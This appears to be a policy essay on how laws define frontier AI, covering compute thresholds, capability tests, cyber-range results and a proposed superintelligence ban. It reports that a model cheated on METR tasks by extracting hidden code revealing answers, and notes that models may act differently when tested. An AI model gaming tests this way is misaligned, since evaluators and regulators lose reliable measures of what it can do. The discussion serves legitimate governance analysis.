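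| New York RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | 10^26 | Most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Llama 3.1 is well above the European figure and well below the American one. President Trump revoked the executive order before the Commerce Department had replaced the interim figure of 10^26, but state legislators kept that figure. Maldonado reports in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that Illinois has also adopted it and that a draft federal bill would too.

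New York amended its RAISE Act before it took effect. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes the version the legislature first passed, which covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. Maldonado notes that this version also covered models derived from larger ones by distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's outputs. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, omits the cost condition and the distillation provision. Operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the 10^26 threshold, and the law applies from the time a developer starts a training run that it intends to take past that threshold.

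### How the EU's presumption works

In California and New York, the compute figure is part of the definition. A developer above it is covered even if it shows that its model is harmless, just as a driver over Washington's THC limit breaks the law even if he shows that he drove well. The EU's figure is closer to Colorado's THC figure, because it supports an inference that the developer or driver can dispute.

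Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", evaluated with suitable technical tools, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

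The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the compute threshold, or of learning that its model will pass it. In the notice, the developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer bears the burden of proof, so if its arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated" and it has not shown that the model lacks systemic risk, the Commission must reject them and the model remains classified as presenting systemic risk.

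The number of operations creates a presumption about capabilities, but in rebuttal the developer has to disprove systemic risk, which also depends on factors such as how many people use the model. Maldonado describes the rebuttal as showing that a model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Such evidence would help a developer, but Article 52 requires a conclusion about risk.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider the criteria in an annex to the Act, which include the model's size, benchmark results and number of business users. The developer may ask for a reassessment six months after the designation if it has new and detailed reasons, and again six months after any refusal. The EU therefore has a remedy when its proxy misses a dangerous model, unlike New York.

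### The case for counting operations

The strongest argument for using training compute is that developers can estimate it before training, because they have to reserve chips long before they know what a model can do. *Recital 112*, part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives this as a reason for requiring early notice. A rule about whether or how to train a model can use that estimate.

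Pistillo and colleagues add that compute is essential for training and that regulators can measure it objectively and verify it afterwards. More compute tends to produce more capable models, although capabilities sometimes appear unexpectedly. Because the largest training runs cost millions of dollars, a high threshold leaves out universities and most small companies.

Regulators could in principle verify training compute, but this is untested. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the European and American rules relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical means of checking them. Cloud companies' billing records already show how many chips a customer used and for how long, so a regulator could compare them with the developer's figure. The records would help less if a developer owned its data centres or divided the work among several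 providers.

### What counts as training

A training compute figure also depends on a judgment about which operations to count. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask whether to include operations used to generate artificial training data, to run training that crashes and restarts from an earlier point, or to try an experimental technique that does not improve the model. A model that kept learning after its release would raise a further difficulty, since almost every use of it might count as training.

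Legislators have answered only some of these questions, and not always in the same way. The preamble to the EU's Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, counts the generation of artificial data. New York's definition mentions fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" but not artificial data, so a model might be above 10^26 under the EU's method and below it under New York's. These are questions of vagueness, like the one about chemical similarity in *Forbes*, but they are easier to resolve because a regulator can publish a list of what to include.

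### What the number misses

A more serious criticism is that the number of operations no longer tracks capability closely enough. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, and computation keeps getting cheaper. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives the example of training a simple model to classify pictures with 93 per cent accuracy, which cost $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A fixed threshold can therefore become both too broad, because more developers can afford to pass it, and too narrow, because models below it become more capable.

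No model on the market had been trained with 10^26 operations when the executive order adopted that threshold in 2023. Maldonado reports that xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025, and that Epoch AI, a research institute, projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had shown models above 10^26 to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of California's SB 1047, which was vetoed in 2024, had chosen the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

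Distillation contributes to the second effect, because a small model can acquire much of a large one's ability with little training compute. Computation used when people run a model matters too. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before it answers and does better on many tasks when it has more time. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in mathematics and programming, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in one design might need only 10^24 in another that uses more computation when it runs. These figures are illustrative, but no change to the training threshold alone could solve this problem.

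A developer might exploit these gaps by keeping its training run just below the threshold and then running the model for longer on each question, or by running hundreds of small models together. But a company competing to build the best model would put itself at a disadvantage by limiting training. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the most powerful models of the next few years will probably exceed any threshold set today. The models a threshold misses are therefore more likely to be small ones with unexpected abilities than the largest companies' flagship products.

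### Which way to move the threshold

Updating the threshold is an obvious remedy, but people who support this may disagree on whether to raise or lower it. Ansari's paper on hardware reports a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want governments to be able to halt dangerous training. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, they propose adjusting the threshold when a new model matches the previous best with less computation, which would normally mean lowering it.

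Each proposal suits a different purpose. A threshold meant to cover only the few most advanced models should rise as the leading companies use more computation, but one meant to cover any model that could help someone make a biological weapon should fall as developers learn to build such a model with less computation. The supercomputer controls had a similar conflict, since a computer fast enough to help design a missile in 1991 was still fast enough in 2000. The government raised the limit anyway, because foreign buyers could get such computers elsewhere.

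*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text and reviewing the proxy regularly. Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", which fits raising the figure better than lowering it. The figure was still 10^25 in the official text of July 2026. New York's new AI office must report each year from 2028 and may recommend changes to the law, but the number is set in the statute.

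### Revenue, spending and benchmark rank

Legislators have tried to adjust the compute threshold by adding a cost condition. The final version of SB 1047 applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. If the price of computation halved every two years, a training run that cost $100 million at the start would cost about $6 million eight years later, and the cost condition would exclude it even if it used more than 10^26 operations. But adding a condition can only shrink the group of models covered, so it can't extend the law to dangerous models that are cheap to train.

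The revenue condition in California and New York serves another purpose, sparing small companies the heavier duties. A company's accounts show its revenue, and New York adds in the revenue of affiliates, so a developer cannot escape the duties by splitting itself up. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a start-up could raise billions of dollars and train a very powerful model without having any sales.

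Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies based on how much they spend. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. That would include the start-up. They also argue that many risks come from the company and not from a particular model, for example when a company guards its research secrets badly and a hostile government steals them. They expect the list of companies at the frontier to change more slowly than the technology.

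The proposal also has gaps. It would not cover a small firm that cheaply distils a powerful model. Its sample wording also defines the relevant research partly by its "express or foreseeable aim" of producing reasoning comparable to human thinking. This would rarely matter for a company that works only on large language models, but lawyers could argue at length over which spending counts at a conglomerate that also develops industrial robots and advertising software.

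Another approach compares models with one another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. This definition is based on what systems can do and updates automatically as the best systems improve. Maldonado similarly wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and revise it regularly.

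A benchmark rank is harder to know in advance, however, because it depends on the finished model and on what competitors release. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that if progress slowed, very few systems might qualify, since the best score from a year ago would be almost as high as the current one. A system trained on specialised biological data might also be dangerous but do badly on general benchmarks. They suggest using several thresholds and covering any system that meets one of them. They also concede that proxies such as compute, revenue and spending are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

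### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of training compute mostly accept these criticisms and reply that the number is only meant for identifying models that deserve a closer look. Pistillo and colleagues call it "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and want regulators to have a way of updating it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari similarly holds that compute thresholds are useful for screening models but insufficient alone.

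This reply is persuasive where crossing the line has mild consequences. In New York, a large developer whose model passes 10^26 operations has to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how it will assess whether the model has dangerous capabilities. If the model turns out to be harmless, the developer has lost time and money on paperwork and testing. The reply would be much weaker if crossing the line meant a ban. The consequences are harsher in Washington, where a driver's THC level is enough for a conviction, so each false positive may punish a sober person.

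A filter does more damage when it misses a dangerous model than when it flags a harmless one, because nobody is then required to look more closely at the dangerous model. The EU's power to designate models below 10^25 operations therefore matters, and New York's law is more exposed to advances in distillation and in computation during use. But the Commission can use that power only if it has evidence of what a smaller model can do, which the number of operations does not provide.

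## What tests of AI capabilities can establish

Giving a model tasks is the most direct way to find out what it can do, however little compute went into training it. By December 2026, the third premise of the measurability objection, that no reliable test exists, was hard to defend for some AI capabilities and still largely true for others. British government testers had shown that two models could take over a well-protected simulated company network. The evidence on whether AI could help beginners do dangerous laboratory work was much weaker.

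### How a capability evaluation works

Testers begin by choosing tasks that represent the capability. To measure mathematical ability, for example, Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard problems written by expert mathematicians. Testers also need a scaffold, or harness, which is the set of tools and instructions around the model. A language model by itself only produces text, so it can only run a program or keep notes during a long task if the scaffold allows it.

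Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a typical test setup. The model can reason at length and run Python code, within a limit of one million tokens. Once it has used 660,000 tokens, it must submit an answer in its next message. The answer is a short program that returns a number or formula. It earns one point if correct and none otherwise.

Testers also decide how many attempts to allow, how much computing power to use and whether to switch off the safeguards that make the public version refuse dangerous requests. They then have to judge what success on the test tasks implies about other tasks. A score is therefore a proxy for the capability, just as the THC in a driver's blood is a proxy for impairment.

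### Why failure proves less than success

If a model solves a task, it has the ability to solve it, unless it memorized the answer from its training data or exploited a fault in the test. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have used a poor scaffold, set the token limit too low or stopped after too few attempts.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports an extreme example from September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward the notes it writes for itself. Astra's best score with it was 62.7 per cent. The other harness used features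 OpenAI designed for its models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with that harness.

A law that applied to models scoring above 80 per cent would have covered Astra under one harness but not the other. Even within the standard harness, Astra's score fell to 17.5 per cent when the testers set it to low reasoning effort. According to ARC Prize, one harness measures how models compare under identical conditions, and the other measures how well a model does with its own maker's tools. The second measurement usually matters more for a law about dangerous capabilities, because a criminal would use the best tools available.

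Comparing scores can be misleading when models are tested with different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol had used the standard harness. Astra's score with that harness was 62.7 per cent, which would have been the fair comparison. Sol's 7.8 per cent also probably understated what it could do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels when it used OpenAI's own harness.

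These results illustrate how a test can show that a capability is present but never that it is absent. Someone who had seen only the 62.7 per cent score could not have known how much the harness was lowering it, and better harnesses may raise other scores that now look final.

Chance can also distort the results. Each run of a long task is expensive, so testers often run a model only five or ten times. A model that succeeds in 30 per cent of its runs will fail all of five runs about one time in six. Testers can reduce this error by paying for more runs, and they can state how large it is. British and American government testers jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) charts 95 per cent confidence intervals for the model's success at turning known software flaws into working attacks. But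 these intervals cover only chance variation, not the possibility that a better scaffold would have doubled the score.

Nobody can give a general figure for how often capability tests miss a capability, because testers would first need a group of models known to have the capability, and identifying those models would require a better test. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

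### When the score depends on what counts as success

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "50 per cent time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long a model can keep running. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The estimate is imprecise, but METR could still use it to judge that the model was only a small advance on its predecessors.

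The method broke down when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, because the model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

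| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given; far beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. The first would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work.

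The gap between the first and last figures exists mainly because there is no agreed concept of success. The testers knew what Sol had done but had to decide whether to count it. The right choice depends on the law's purpose. An employer who wants working software gets nothing from a model that steals the answer key, so a law about automating jobs can reasonably count cheating as failure. For a law about computer attacks, the ability to get into hidden files is close to the capability the legislature is worried about. A drafter could settle the question by specifying what a model must achieve and by which means.

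Drafting a rule more carefully would not help with the middle figure, though. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the test became too inaccurate to use. METR needed new tasks that were longer and harder to cheat on.

### Errors in the answer key

A test can also be wrong because its writers made mistakes. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems. In June it released a second version that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42 per cent of the set.

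Here a test exists, but it is wrong too often. The errors were hard to see because few people can check answers to problems that take a specialist several hours or days. They also tended to understate models' ability. If the answer key is wrong for a third of the problems, a model that solves every problem correctly scores about 67 per cent. Mistakes in scoring software have the same effect. In January, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded a fault in the grader for one problem, and five OpenAI models gained credit for correct answers when Epoch regraded them.

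Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores were higher across the board in the corrected version, but the ranking of models hardly changed. If a law covered the models closest to the best score, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, the errors might therefore have had little effect on which models it covered. Under a law with a fixed threshold score, a model could have crossed the threshold in June without being changed.

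Mathematics also offers a partial remedy. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a newer benchmark of 68 unsolved problems written in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The testers do not need to know the answer beforehand, and a model cannot have memorised a solution that did not exist. Someone still has to translate each problem into Lean correctly, since a mistranslated problem might be much easier to prove than the real one. Few dangerous capabilities can be checked this strictly. For example, a computer can verify a stolen password, but not whether a set of laboratory instructions would work.

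### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Researchers can test whether instructions work by asking people to follow them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people from the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without instructors on tasks that resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

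Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the group without AI to succeed and had chosen the trial's size on that basis. The trial is another example of a test that is wrong too often, because with so few successes it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the tasks.

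Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent in the other group, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. A trial cannot show that AI gives novices no help, but the upper end of this range makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 tripled the success of similar novices on similar tasks.

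The trial's conditions matter a good deal when interpreting its result. Many participants found it hard to get good help from the models, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. A determined person with more practice might do better, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also measured an effect, the change that AI made to what people achieved, whereas most benchmarks measure a capability of the model alone. Models had beaten experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge before the trial began, so regulators could have reached opposite conclusions about the same models depending on whether the law relied on those tests or on the trial.

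The trial ended in August 2025, and by the time the paper came out in February 2026, all three companies had released newer models. A trial of this length can help a legislature judge roughly how large a risk is, but it is too slow for a regulator who must decide whether a company may release a model next month.

### Britain's cyber ranges

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has much firmer evidence about computer attacks. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a small company, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to finish the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

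AISI concluded cautiously that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The model had failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. But it got stuck on that range's ordinary office computers, so the failure was little evidence of whether it could attack the equipment. Its results were also still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit. The caution proved justified within weeks, when AISI reported in May that a newer version of the model had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

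AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It represents a research company with strong security controls, and the designers planted no route for the attacker. AISI told the model to recover an encoded form of the password for the main administrator's account in the research network, and gave it no hints. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

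AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the simulation in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with one further run cut short by a technical fault. A model that succeeded 78 per cent of the time would manage 12 successes in a row only about once in 20 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so the test is cheap to repeat.

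These results meet most of the definition of a reliable test. Repeated runs gave the same result, and the older model failed, so the range was not simply easy. A false positive is unlikely, because a model cannot guess the encoded password. A court could find beyond reasonable doubt that the two Astra models can take over a network of this kind from where they started.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router gave the models a better position than AISI had intended, letting them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the computers on the edge of the network. The results therefore do not show that the models could have got in from outside. The range also had automatic defences but no human defenders, some Windows protections were off, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Peter Haigh of the NCSC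 said the results did not prove that AI could reliably compromise "any hardened organization today" or evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

Other limits of the test could instead make it understate what the models can do. AISI thought better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human assistant could each improve the results, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's advice to read the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A floor may be all that a regulator needs if a law applies once a model can do at least a certain amount of damage. It is much less useful to a developer who wants to prove that a model falls below that threshold.

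The Zero Energy results also came out almost three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so a regulator could not have used them to decide whether to allow the release.

### OpenAI's decision about Astra

OpenAI had to make that decision in the summer, with less evidence. Its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy first published in 2023, sets capability levels at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

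On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that Astra's early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. Without waiting for a firmer answer, the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model for risky actions wherever it could act on its own, including in training. In effect, OpenAI put the burden of proof on the claim that the model was safe to handle normally. It was reasonable to adopt these measures on weak evidence because OpenAI could easily have reversed them if later tests had been reassuring.

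By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to declare that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the solutions might have been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate work led by experts, Astra found new flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and combined them into working attacks.

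The previously unknown flaws are the most convincing part of this evidence, because a model cannot have memorised something nobody had discovered. But OpenAI does not say how many systems count as "many", so two experts could accept all the results and still disagree about whether a browser, an operating system and V8 are enough. The Zero Energy results later gave independent support under the other branch of the definition, since AISI had given the models only a goal. According to *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, an article on the Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro, AISI considered the models' behaviour there consistent with OpenAI's rating.

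Although Astra had reached the Critical level, OpenAI judged that its new safeguards had reduced the risk enough and launched the model two days later, with tighter limits on access to its most advanced cyber abilities (OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the launch). OpenAI had also defined the threshold, run most of the tests and decided how to act on the results.

A decision that a model is below a threshold requires different evidence. In June METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement, a separate category in OpenAI's framework, even though METR's time-horizon test had not produced a usable figure. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress, both of which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The inference was sensible, but it depended partly on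 OpenAI's figures about its own model. METR disclosed that OpenAI had a right to review its post about the evaluation before publication. It said the review had not changed its conclusions but advised readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

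## AI rules that name the capability itself

OpenAI wrote its own definition of a Critical model and decided when Astra had met it. Governments have also tried to define AI models by what they can do. An American executive order, a Californian bill and the EU's AI Act all used capabilities to identify models whose developers would have extra duties, and each backed up its description with a training-compute figure. A bill introduced in Congress in September 2026 would go much further, permanently banning some capabilities and imprisoning people who break the ban. The same questions apply to each text: whether it is clear what must be present, who has to prove it and how surely, whether a developer can know the answer before training, and what happens if nobody ever devises a test.

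### "Exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit"

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 defined a "dual-use foundation model" in two ways. One was the interim compute figure. The other, which *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes, covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain weapons of mass destruction, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws against many targets, and evading human control through deception.

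The order included the words about modification because a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but other people may be able to undo that training with little effort. For the same reason, it disregarded such safeguards. But it did not define "easily". A week of further training is easy for a large laboratory but beyond most individuals. The order also did not specify whether a new harness counted as a modification, although Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much difference a harness can make.

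The example about non-experts also depends on an effect, because testing it requires comparing what people achieve with and without the model. Even the laboratory trial with 153 novices could not settle that comparison.

These gaps did little damage, because companies never had to apply the description. It guided officials as they wrote technical conditions for reporting, while companies had the interim compute figure to follow. *Legal Considerations* describes a similar advantage in pairing a statute's broad definition with a detailed one that an agency can update. Because President Trump revoked the order, nobody learned whether officials could turn the description into a workable test.

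### California's comparison with the models of 2024

The version of California's SB 1047 that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough computing power that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" on common benchmarks to a 2024 model above that threshold. The drafters added this clause to keep the law up to date as developers learned to do more with less computation.

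A developer could have applied the clause before training, because it depended on a reasonable expectation rather than a result. Developers routinely forecast a large model's general performance from smaller ones, and a developer that forecast carefully would have had a good defence if the model turned out better than expected. The required level also stayed fixed, and checking whether a new model is at least as good as an old one is easier than measuring exactly how good it is.

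But no model passed 10^26 operations until 2025, so a developer would have had to imagine a 2024 model of that size. Judges had a similar difficulty in *Johnson*, where they had to picture an ordinary burglary. The developer's problem was milder, because real models just below the threshold gave a fair idea of what one above it could do. The wording also tied expected performance to the amount of computing power. A small model that had acquired unusual ability through distillation might not have been covered, because nobody would normally expect that ability from so little computation.

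A fixed level covers more developers every year, as ordinary companies catch up with the leaders' earlier abilities. Critics said the bill would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version dropped the clause and added the $100 million cost condition, which excluded the cheap but capable models the clause was meant to cover. However, it was more exact than the executive order about modification, because it said that fine-tuning a covered model created a new one if the work used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

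### Europe's comparison with the best models

Article 3(64) of the EU's AI Act also defines capabilities by comparison, but not to a fixed standard. A model has "high-impact capabilities" if its capabilities match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Maldonado cites this as an example of the kind of definition she wants because it changes with the technology.

However, a rule that compares models with the most advanced ones at the time can stop covering a model that is still dangerous. Suppose a model in 2026 can help a beginner make a biological weapon. If much better models appear in 2028, the older one no longer matches the most advanced, but it can still help the beginner. California's draft would have kept covering that model, along with a growing number of harmless ones.

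Article 3(64) does not specify how close a model must come to count as a match, or which capabilities to compare when one model leads in mathematics and another in biology. Article 51 bases the assessment on "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks, and lets the European Commission add benchmarks as technology changes. According to Maldonado, the EU's voluntary code of practice limits systemic risk to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An assessor can use these four risks to choose relevant tests, but still has no threshold for judging the results.

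The EU can tolerate the lack of a good capability test because the compute presumption settles most cases. Even if no such test is ever developed, models above 10^25 operations will stay classified as posing systemic risk unless their developers disprove it. The Commission will struggle only with smaller models, for which it has to argue for classification itself. Mistakes are also easier to tolerate because a developer whose model is wrongly classified loses only time and money.

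### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced this bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, which it defines in two alternative ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary for the announcement, summarises early versions of both definitions. Sanders and Casar had tightened both by the later release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

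| A system is covered if it has | At the announcement | At introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level or superhuman ability | Capabilities that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" | Capabilities that exceed human performance "across most domains" |
| Power over humanity | The ability to plan and execute humanity's disempowerment, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the U.S. government | The ability to "destroy or disempower humanity", including by overthrowing the federal government |

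*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's text in much the same terms as the later release. The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, defined as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

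People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution.

The bill was not close to becoming law by the end of 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass Congress, which Republicans then controlled. After the November elections, Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reported that Democrats had won both chambers and that the bill's two versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, which would be on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. President Trump could also veto a new bill. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*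 quotes him telling the UN General Assembly in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence".

### Whether Astra exceeds human performance

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that equals human reasoning. A prosecutor could cite that remark to argue that Astra met the human-performance definition. Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own tools and took over AISI's hardest simulated network. Like earlier chatbots, it can answer questions about more languages, laws and chemicals than almost any person.

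OpenAI's lawyers would reply that Astra scored only 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard tools, while people can solve every game in the test. They could add that a remark by a company's president is not a measurement, and that computer attacks and puzzle games are only two of many domains.

The prosecutor would have had the stronger case under the 3 September wording, because a "broad range" of tasks can be much less than a majority and a system only had to match people. If "human" meant an ordinary adult, many chatbots older than Astra would also have qualified.

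The later wording helps OpenAI, but nobody can say whether a system beats people in "most" domains without a list of domains. If the list were of university subjects, Astra would probably know more than most adults about nearly all of them. For a list of occupations, someone would have to find out whether Astra could plan a building project or run a school for a year. "Human" could also mean an average adult, a trained professional or the cleverest person alive. Sanders wrote on X of a mind "smarter than any human", a much stricter test than the one in his bill.

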